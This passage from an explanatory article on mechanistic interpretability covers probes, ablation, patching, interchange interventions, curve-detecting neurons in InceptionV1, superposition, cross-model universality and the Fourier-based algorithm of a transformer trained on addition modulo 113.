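# Identifying concepts with mechanisms inside a single trained neural network

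## Networks, concepts, mechanisms and the tests that connect them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, but the computations it produces carry no labels, so researchers have to work out what they are. Many results in the field are claims that a network represents some concept in a particular part. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes an imaginary case in which BERT, a language model from Google, sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose the researcher adds that BERT represents the difference between nouns and verbs in its sixth layer. That claim combines several others, which need different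 evidence and can be false separately.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes on a new one. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are the network's activations. The weights, which training adjusts, stay the same from one input to the next. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

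Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it, so something that layer 3 writes can still be there for layer 9 to read. Layers do this through MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks and attention heads. An MLP block is a bank of neurons that processes each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head gives a weight to each token it can read from, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the stream at i. In models that generate text, a head can read only from the current token and earlier ones. Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and whole layers are components, which are parts whose boundaries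 the architecture fixes before training starts.

Concepts do not have to match those boundaries. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, list early studies that tied single neurons in language models to sentiment, syntax or bias. But as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and attention heads have the same problem.

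*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes a toy example in which individual neurons are the wrong units even though no information is missing. A small network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation depends on both inputs. The input (1, 0) produces activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and the input (0, 1) produces about 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying the first activation by 0.94 and the second by −0.34, then adding the products, recovers the value of x₁. The pair (0.94, −0.34) is a direction in activation space, and the sum of products is the projection of the activations onto that direction. The next step of the network computes the correct output from the rotated pair.

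Researchers often call such a direction a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the thing inside the network and sometimes the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. It helps to use "concept" for a property or category that people can name and label without looking inside the network, such as "noun", and "feature" for a unit proposed by some analysis, which may or may not match a concept. A mechanism is a set of parts and the computation they carry out. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out one task.

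Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and try to work out what each part does, with concept-based work, in which they choose a concept and look for a part that matches it. The sixth-layer claim about BERT is concept-based, so there is a risk that researchers find "noun" because it was the only concept they looked for.

### Four claims of rising strength

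The claim that a part of a network represents a concept can mean any of the following.

1. The concept is *readable*: someone who had only the activations could tell whether the concept applies to the input.
2. The concept is *used*: the network's output depends on that information.
3. The use is *localised*: the dependence runs through a named part, and the rest of the network does not do the same job.
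4. The part is *identified* with the concept: an account explains what in the input sets the part off and what the part does further on, and rival accounts fit the evidence less well.

Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, although a pedestrian's route does not depend on that information. BERT's sixth layer might likewise carry the difference between nouns and verbs without BERT using it. Or BERT might use the difference but carry it in layers 4 to 9, so naming only the sixth layer would be misleading, though true. Or the sixth layer might be the right location, but what it carries might be better described as "word that can follow a verb directly" than as "noun". The two descriptions would coincide most of the time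 in ordinary English text.

Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for identifying a concept with a mechanism should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. They require the second kind, and argue that each network has a single idealised explanation for others to approximate. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. In biology, they note, the firing of a nerve cell is treated as a basic event for some purposes and broken down into the behaviour of ion channels for others. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

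Much of the experimental work can proceed without settling the dispute, since someone who accepts many good descriptions can still reject one that predicts the wrong result. The dispute starts to matter when two incompatible accounts pass every available test. On the first view, at least one of them is wrong and more work should show which, while on the second there may be nothing further to find.

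### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into something one can check in a language model. The setting is a system S that performs a task D, where D is a set of inputs plus a way of scoring outputs. Cut the system at some point, for instance at the residual stream after the sixth layer. Everything below the cut turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and everything above it turns h(s) into an output. Collect the vectors for all inputs in the task and call the collection h(D). It represents a property Z if three things hold:

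- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: S uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to get Z wrong for some input s.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and explicitly not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

Information has a precise sense. Yetman, whose own account shares this criterion, spells it out as mutual information:

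I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If half the words in a test set are nouns and half are verbs, the part of speech has an entropy of 1 bit. An activation that predicts the part of speech correctly every time leaves no surprise, so it carries the full bit. One that predicts it correctly nine times in ten, for nouns and verbs alike, carries about 0.53 bits. Any amount above zero formally counts as information about the concept, so information alone is a weak requirement.

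The misrepresentation criterion exists because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In the BERT example, the model reaches the wrong verdict because the vector at "waltzes" is one that the later layers normally treat as representing a verb.

Yetman objects to two of these choices. The first is tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help to explain a walk between any two points in the city, so a representation that exists only relative to the walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre explains too little. The second is the treatment of misrepresentation, because a person's success with a map doesn't always depend on the map's overall accuracy. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down fails reliably, while a driver who keeps to the highways does very well with a map that is right only about the highways.

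Both points seem fair as philosophy, but the misrepresentation criterion is still useful for designing experiments, which the map examples don't address. If the sixth layer encodes "noun" for a word and later layers rely on it, then changing that value to "verb" should produce the specific mistakes expected from treating the word as a verb. An experiment on one task supports a claim only about that task.

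Harding's three criteria correspond to the claims that a concept is readable and that it is used. They do not establish localisation on their own, because the residual stream carries information to later layers, so all three can hold at several layers.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

The standard tool for showing that a concept is readable is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the network, stores the vector at a chosen layer and position for each, fits the classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Most probes are linear. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applies one at every layer to the activation x at the last token before a model answers "True" or "False":

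P(y = True | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Training the probe sets the vector w and the number b, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since w·x is the projection of x onto w, up to a scaling factor, the w of a linear probe that works is also a candidate direction.

Probing studies multiplied between 2016 and 2019. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit them with a rich catalogue of what activations contain but urge care about what follows from it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) similarly notes that it is not obvious what one may infer from a probe's good accuracy. According to the history that Saphra and Wiegreffe tell, many badly controlled probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. This can happen because, if every word gets its own random vector, the vector still identifies the word, and a probe with enough training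 data can itself learn which words are nouns. A sensible control is to train the same probe on an untrained network and compare the results. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe will miss a concept that the activations hold in some nonlinear form. Even high accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept.

Showing that a network uses a part to make a distinction requires intervening on that part. Ablation removes the part's contribution by replacing it with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. If BERT then fails on sentences that depend on telling nouns from verbs but does as well as before on others, the part matters for that distinction. The replacement can itself cause damage. For example, if the part never normally takes the value zero, setting it to zero may give later layers input unlike anything they met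 in training. A small effect does not prove that the part is irrelevant, since another part may do the same work. Even a large effect does not show that the part performs the computation, because it may only pass on information computed elsewhere.

Patching replaces the part's activation with a specific one from another run. For example, a researcher can copy the activation at "waltzes" in "She waltzes with her brother", where the word is a verb, into the run on "John danced waltzes across the room", where it is a noun. If BERT accepted the second sentence before the patch and rejects it afterwards, then the patched part carries some difference between the two occurrences that affects the verdict. That difference may not be part of speech, because the verb is also singular and in the present tense, while the noun is a plural object. Careful studies therefore use pairs of inputs that differ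 as little as possible.

The size of the patched part also matters. If a researcher patches the residual stream at every position after some layer, the output must match the other run's output, because later layers receive no other input. This follows from the architecture and would hold for any concept. A patch is informative when a small part has a large, specific effect and the neighbouring parts do not.

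Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation, so that x becomes x + αv, and the researcher measures how the output changes as α grows. If v is the "verb" direction from a probe, we would expect BERT to start rejecting grammatical sentences in which the steered word is a noun. Success shows that the direction can control the behaviour. It does not show that the network relies on that direction without steering, particularly if the effect appears only at values of α that move the activation far outside its usual range.

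### Interchange interventions

Patching is a stricter test if the researcher writes down the expected result beforehand. This idea underlies causal abstraction, a framework whose mathematics Geiger and colleagues supply. It compares two causal models. One is the network, with a variable for every neuron, and the other is a short algorithm with a few variables that people understand. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule that translates their activations into values of the variable. Any leftover neurons are ignored. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two models always correspond, meaning that fixing a group of neurons and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then fixing the variable.

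The main test is the interchange intervention, which uses a base input and a source input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, the network normally outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source. To test the proposal, we run the network on the source, save the activations of that group, and put them into a run on the base. In the proposed algorithm, the same swap changes a + b from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so if the proposal is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

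If the network outputs 12, the proposal has passed a test that it could have failed. It has also passed a weaker one than it may seem. Suppose that the network really computes b + c first and that the group holds this sum. The swap brings in 5 + 6 = 11, the base contributes a = 1, and the output is again 12. The two inputs differ by 3 in every place, so exchanging any two of the three numbers has the same effect. A source of 4, 5, 10 separates the proposals:

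| What the swapped group holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The test therefore needs many well-chosen pairs of base and source inputs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention.

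Geiger and colleagues give a fuller example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. They build a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for each of the two pair comparisons. If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. Putting the source's first comparison into the base should therefore change the answer to True, and it does. With three possible shapes, the network and the algorithm agree on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two.

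When a network learns the task from data, inspecting its weights does not show whether it follows the algorithm. In this case, the method searches for a rotation of the activations that makes the alignment work, much like undoing the 20-degree tilt. This gives the researcher or search procedure more freedom in choosing the alignment, and there are proofs that with enough freedom the test becomes too easy to pass.

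### One model or every model

Even a finding that passes all these tests concerns only one trained network. Philosophers of mind already have terms for the step from one case to all cases. A type identity theory of pain holds that pain, as a kind, is a certain kind of brain state. A token identity theory holds only that each particular pain is some particular brain event, and leaves open whether those events have anything physical in common. For networks, the natural counterpart of a single brain event is a single trained model. Token identity is then the claim that a concept is a particular mechanism in one model, and type identity is the claim that it is the same kind of mechanism in every model that has the concept.

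The classic argument against type identity is multiple realisability, which Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s. If pain is identical to a certain state of the human brain, then every creature in pain must have that state. But an octopus can presumably feel pain, and its nervous system is very unlike a human one, so pain cannot be that state. Likewise, if two networks both have a concept but only one has a given mechanism, then the concept is not that mechanism.

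Networks that compute the same function can differ in the algorithm they use or in how they implement it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr a distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that meets the goal, and the hardware or weights that carry out the algorithm. For example, an algorithm for adding three numbers can compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), and one network can implement an algorithm in four separate neurons while another implements the same algorithm along a direction that isn't aligned with any single neuron. The degenerate case is a look-up table, which Yetman notes can reproduce any finite function that a system computes with representations. A table for the sum of three one-digit numbers would have 1,000 entries, and no part of it would represent the intermediate sum a + b.

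The possibility of such alternatives does not show that training ever produces them. Yetman argues against one of them, the table, by citing a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. After training on data from which a quarter of the possible game tree was missing, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which is hard to explain if it had stored a list of answers. The argument from multiple realisability counts against a claim about real networks only to the extent that real networks differ in their mechanisms.

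A defender of type identity can also weaken the claim in one of two ways. The first is to narrow its scope. David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be one thing in humans and another in octopuses, and a claim about networks can likewise be restricted to, say, small transformers with a particular training set. The second is to describe the mechanism so broadly that every case fits, for example as "whatever holds a + b and passes it on". This gives up more, because the broader description can no longer be used to decide which neurons or directions to look for in a new model.

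Part of the difficulty is that "the same mechanism" has no single meaning. An address will not do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, have no reason to put the same job in head 1 of layer 3. Physiologists face a similar problem, because nerve cells differ from one animal to the next, and they match cells by such things as gene expression, connections and apparent function. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

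- Function: both models contain heads that attend to the preceding token.
- Position: in both models, those heads lie about halfway up the stack of layers.
- Development: in both models, they appear after about two billion tokens of training.
- Relation: in both models, they sit in the layer just before a set of heads that depends on them.
- Configuration: in both models, their weights fall in the same region of weight space.

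Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. But mechanisms would also share a function if the concept were multiply realisable, with different mechanisms doing the same job. The case for type identity therefore has to rest on the other four axes, which may not agree with each other. In Trott's experiment, the timing of development matched across seeds far better than position did.

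## Curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with labels such as dog breeds and household objects. None of the labels concern lines or curves, but in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that some of the model's neurons detect curves. The ten clearest cases are in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. The team, then at OpenAI, expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. Their work is still a good example of how to tie one concept to single neurons.

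InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weights to every patch of the image and produces a grid of activations. The curve neurons in mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. In the main study of their behaviour, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, separate four claims that "these neurons detect curves" could mean:

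- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: they have no second, unrelated job.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. For the curve neurons, this always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for finding varied images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence of causation that a collection of photographs cannot. But it shows only what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and a neuron that responds most to curves could still respond weakly to something else.

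Cammarata and colleagues studied how one neuron, 3b:379, responds to ImageNet photographs by sampling images from every level of activation, including negative values from before the ReLU. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from clean arcs at the expected orientation, and weak ones from arcs that were too flat or slightly tilted. Images with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines, and the most negative values came from arcs turned by more than 45 degrees. This is roughly what one would expect if the neuron measures how well a patch matches one particular arc.

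Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks, but the researchers found evidence that it responds to the curves in them rather than to clocks. They traced each of its activations back one layer, to mixed3a (3a for short). Multiplying each activation in 3a by its weight gives its exact contribution to the neuron's value before the ReLU. When the researchers turned these contributions back into a picture, it showed the curves in the photograph.

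Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or none of these. The labels matched the neuron's activations well, but strong activations are so rare that the neuron would fire weakly or not at all on most images labelled "curve". The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors. They then weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency to estimate its contribution to the neuron's average output. They estimate that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output.

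Much of the activation remains to be explained. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that it comes from noise and from faint curves that the labeller missed, and their traced-back pictures show subtle curves in many of the images. These pictures are weaker evidence here than in the clock case. They show the mixed3a neurons that excited 3b:379, and many of those neurons detect lines and curves, so noise that excited the right ones could also look like a curve. Purity seems to have the least direct support of the four claims, though the experiments make it unlikely that 3b:379 has a second function that it performs often.

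Tuning curves, a standard tool in neuroscience, show how a response changes as one property of the input varies. The researchers rotated photographs that excite one curve neuron. The response fell off smoothly on either side of the best orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. There would be no reason to expect this sequence if one neuron responded to cup rims and another to eyebrows.

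The team also drew its own curves, because the radius and orientation of curves in photographs are not known in advance. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour, the brightness or whether the shape was filled in made little difference, which is the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

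The drawings also showed that the neurons respond to curvature as well as to the direction of edges. A neuron responds somewhat to straight edges, and it fires at a sharp corner when either side lines up with part of its preferred arc. It fires more as the corner becomes rounder.

Two results fit the simple account less well. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can change the neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so "curve at this orientation" describes its overall behaviour better than its response to any particular image. The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations, including two large ones. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

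### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

Olah and colleagues studied how the neurons detect curves, which these experiments do not show, by looking at the weights between the smaller curve detectors in mixed3a and the full ones in mixed3b. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. Between two detectors of similar orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

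This makes it less likely that the neuron stores separate templates for clocks, wheels and plates that happen to share an outline. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of another way to activate the neuron strongly, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Their grids are also slightly simplified, since each combines two steps of the network and leaves out the ReLU between them.

The curve neurons' outgoing weights connect them to detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, which use them in the expected way. These connections are relevant to Harding's requirement that the system use the information it carries, but they don't show how much worse InceptionV1 would classify images without the ten neurons. Measuring that would require an ablation.

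As a final argument for their account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial curve neurons responded approximately as the natural ones do. At least for drawn curves, then, the main pattern of responses can arise without the unexplained small weights, which a skeptic could previously have held responsible for it. Other algorithms might do as well, but the researchers derived this one from the network's own weights rather than searching for anything that reproduces the responses.

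The evidence for localisation is more mixed. Cammarata and colleagues found curve neurons in four consecutive layers, of which mixed3b is the third. Those in the first two layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but those in mixed3b do not. In the fourth layer, one neuron looked like an upward-facing curve detector with odd behaviour at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. The researchers say that deciding whether a neuron detects curves or objects is a judgement call at this depth. The ten neurons are one stage of a longer computation, and each detects curves near one orientation, so it would be too strong to say that they simply are the concept "curve" in InceptionV1.

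### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

The same approach is harder to apply to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In a later layer of InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these might share some subtle property, such as shininess, but feature visualisation produced separate images of whiskers, furry legs and car fronts. Weights between such neurons are much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each covers 25 possible relations between concepts.

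Polysemantic neurons seem to arise even when a network has already separated the things they respond to. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can tell from the overall pattern which one is present.

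Superposition affects even the curve family. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a method that re-describes activations as sums of a few learned directions, to the branch of mixed3b that holds most of the curve neurons. Some directions closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations those neurons didn't cover. One neuron that responds to two orientations split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton required a sparser description. Gorton presents these as examples from very early work. They suggest that the ten neurons were a convenient subset of the layer's curve features, and that some of the others lie along directions that no single neuron matches.

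### Searching for units with a controlled error rate

Months of work on ten neurons is also hard to repeat for a whole network. A researcher who instead scans hundreds of neurons for the one that best tracks a concept will usually find a candidate, because some neurons will appear to track the concept by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) presents a search procedure that limits the risk of such false matches.

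The procedure starts with a trained network and a target, such as the quantity that the network predicts. Every unit in a layer gets a score on every input. The score can be its activation, or a relevance score that estimates how much it contributes to the output. Using one sample of data, the procedure groups units whose scores rise and fall together into a tree, with the whole layer at the top and single units at the bottom. It then uses a separate sample to test the groups from the top down. The hypothesis to reject for a group C is

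Y ⊥ S_C | S_rest

The hypothesis is that, once the scores of all the other units in the layer are known, the scores of group C add no information about the target Y. To test this, the method predicts both Y and the scores in C from the remaining units, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. It moves on to the subgroups of C only if the test rejects the hypothesis.

The threshold is stricter for smaller groups. In a layer of M units, a group of size |C| passes only if its p-value is at most α|C|/M. With 100 units and α = 0.05, the p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.01 for a group of 20 and 0.0005 for a single unit. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of any false positive in the tree is at most 5%.

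In a simulation with 32 artificial units, the procedure kept the rate of false positives close to that level. Picking the units with the highest average scores included a wrong one almost every time. When two units detected patterns that nearly always occurred together, the procedure found the pair even in the smallest samples but needed 2,000 examples or more to pick out the individual units reliably. It also selected 112 of 352 units in a network that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA in 12 cell types. Many of the patterns these units detect match sequences that biologists already associate with those cell types.

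The guarantee covers only the selection of units that carry information about the target. The concept comes from a later, descriptive look at what those units detect. With activation scores, a unit can pass even if the network never uses it. Relevance scores address that problem, but neither version shows that the detected pattern causes the outcome. The evaluation covered only DNA models. In principle, the test could run on mixed3b with "contains a curve at this orientation" as the target. 3b:379 might then fail by itself because neighbouring curve neurons respond to many of the same arcs, but a group of them might pass.

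### From InceptionV1 to other networks

So far, all the evidence about curves comes from one trained network. In the essay that introduced the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They reported curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which are all convolutional image classifiers but have different architectures. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3 and in networks trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs.

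They called the evidence from this informal comparison anecdotal. They wrote that a proper test would first characterise several features and show that the same features form in many models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated neurons would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would often fire together while computing different things. In Trott's terms, the comparison gave some evidence for a shared function, but claims about shared connections or weights would need the further work. The team planned a separate article on model comparison.

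Curve neurons in many models, including some trained on Places365, respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. This gives the hypothesis a little more support. A neuron could detect curves without this property, so sharing it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than sharing a response to curves, which any working curve detector would have. But the property may come from the photographs, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, and quite different mechanisms could then acquire it. Cammarata and colleagues list several explanations and do not favour one.

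Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, test the more general prediction that more selective units are more likely to have counterparts in another system. The prediction comes from a mathematical argument about when training makes each neuron encode exactly one of the hidden variables behind the data. In the version that applies to single neurons, the sufficient conditions include exactly as many neurons as relevant variables, activations that are never negative, and a pressure to keep activations small. If two networks recover the same variables in this way, their neurons should match.

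In their own simulations with five hidden variables and ten random starting points, only three runs came close to one variable per neuron within a million updates. All ten did with weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. Networks that learn the same task from the same data can therefore differ in whether single neurons are the right place to look for a concept.

For real networks nobody knows the true hidden variables, so Zhou and Klindt use a selectivity score that is high when the inputs that excite a unit resemble each other. To find counterparts, they compare a unit's activations aᵢ with those of every unit bⱼ in the other system, over the same inputs, and keep the strongest correlation:

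match(i) = maxⱼ |corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Zhou and Klindt then asked whether more selective units have better matches. They tested VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and DINOv2, on 50,000 ImageNet images. The association was positive in all twelve comparisons (six pairs of networks, each compared in both directions). It was also positive, but weaker, among three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, tested on 100,000 common words presented one at a time.

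They also compared recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, with 110 neurons in one animal and 58 in the other. The results are compatible with the prediction but barely support it. The correlations between selectivity and match were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31), depending on which animal's neurons they tried to match. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even the larger would mean that selectivity accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in how well neurons match.

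The vision result is more convincing, but it shows a tendency across units and doesn't establish that any particular concept has the same mechanism everywhere. The match score is also a correlation, so it can't be used to distinguish the fur detector from the dog-body detector. And the units come from late in each network, where models that learn the same categories have an obvious reason to respond alike, while curve detectors form in much earlier layers.

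*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* comes closer to the comparison of circuits that Olah and colleagues wanted. It learns one set of features shared by two large vision models, across their layers, and extracts the circuits that recognise a given class. A few hundred shared features per pair of models were typically enough to retain 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Because training favours features that serve both models, this result shows that a shared description works well, but not whether each model would yield the same features if studied alone.

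Two models can behave alike without sharing circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how language models compare numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models did this in much the same way at different sizes, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

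## A small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113

Arithmetic has no borderline cases, so a claim about a network that does arithmetic can be tested more precisely than a claim about a curve neuron, because people can disagree about whether a faint arc in a photograph counts as a curve. In addition modulo P, the count returns to 0 after P − 1, as the hours do on a clock face, so 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm that one transformer had learned. Their account covers the computation from input to output, whereas the work on curve detectors explained one stage of a much longer computation.

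The network reads the tokens a, b and "=". At the "=" token, it produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and it predicts the answer with the highest logit. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. As with the model that learned Othello, memorized training answers cannot explain the network's success on unseen cases.

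### Addition as rotation

The method places the numbers around a circle. A whole number k, the frequency, sets the spacing, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Turning through the angle for a and then through the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. A full turn changes nothing, which takes care of the modulus. The work is divided as follows:

1. The embedding matrix, which gives each token its initial vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
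2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits, score every candidate answer c:
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The same weights add up the scores from several frequencies.

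Only step 2 has to multiply input-dependent quantities by each other. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so the network can store them in its weights.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1, so that w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for a, and 0.623 and −0.782 for b. Step 2 gives

cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.22
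sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) ≈ 0.97

These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, because 9 and 2 differ by one full turn. For c = 2, step 3 therefore multiplies each number by itself and adds the results, which gives 1, the largest value a cosine can take. For c = 3 it gives (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43) ≈ 0.62. The full set of scores, with the two other frequencies available for a modulus of 7, is:

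| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1, but each has different runners-up, so adding the rows widens the gap between the correct answer and the next best from 0.38 to 3.5. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers on the circle, because a single frequency then separates the top two answers by only about 0.0015. For instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both of those frequencies but scores −0.65 at k = 52.

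### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to see which frequencies the weights contain. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding matrix. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights that lead from the MLP neurons to the logits are a combination of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of those five frequencies, plus a remainder that is less than 0.55% of the whole.

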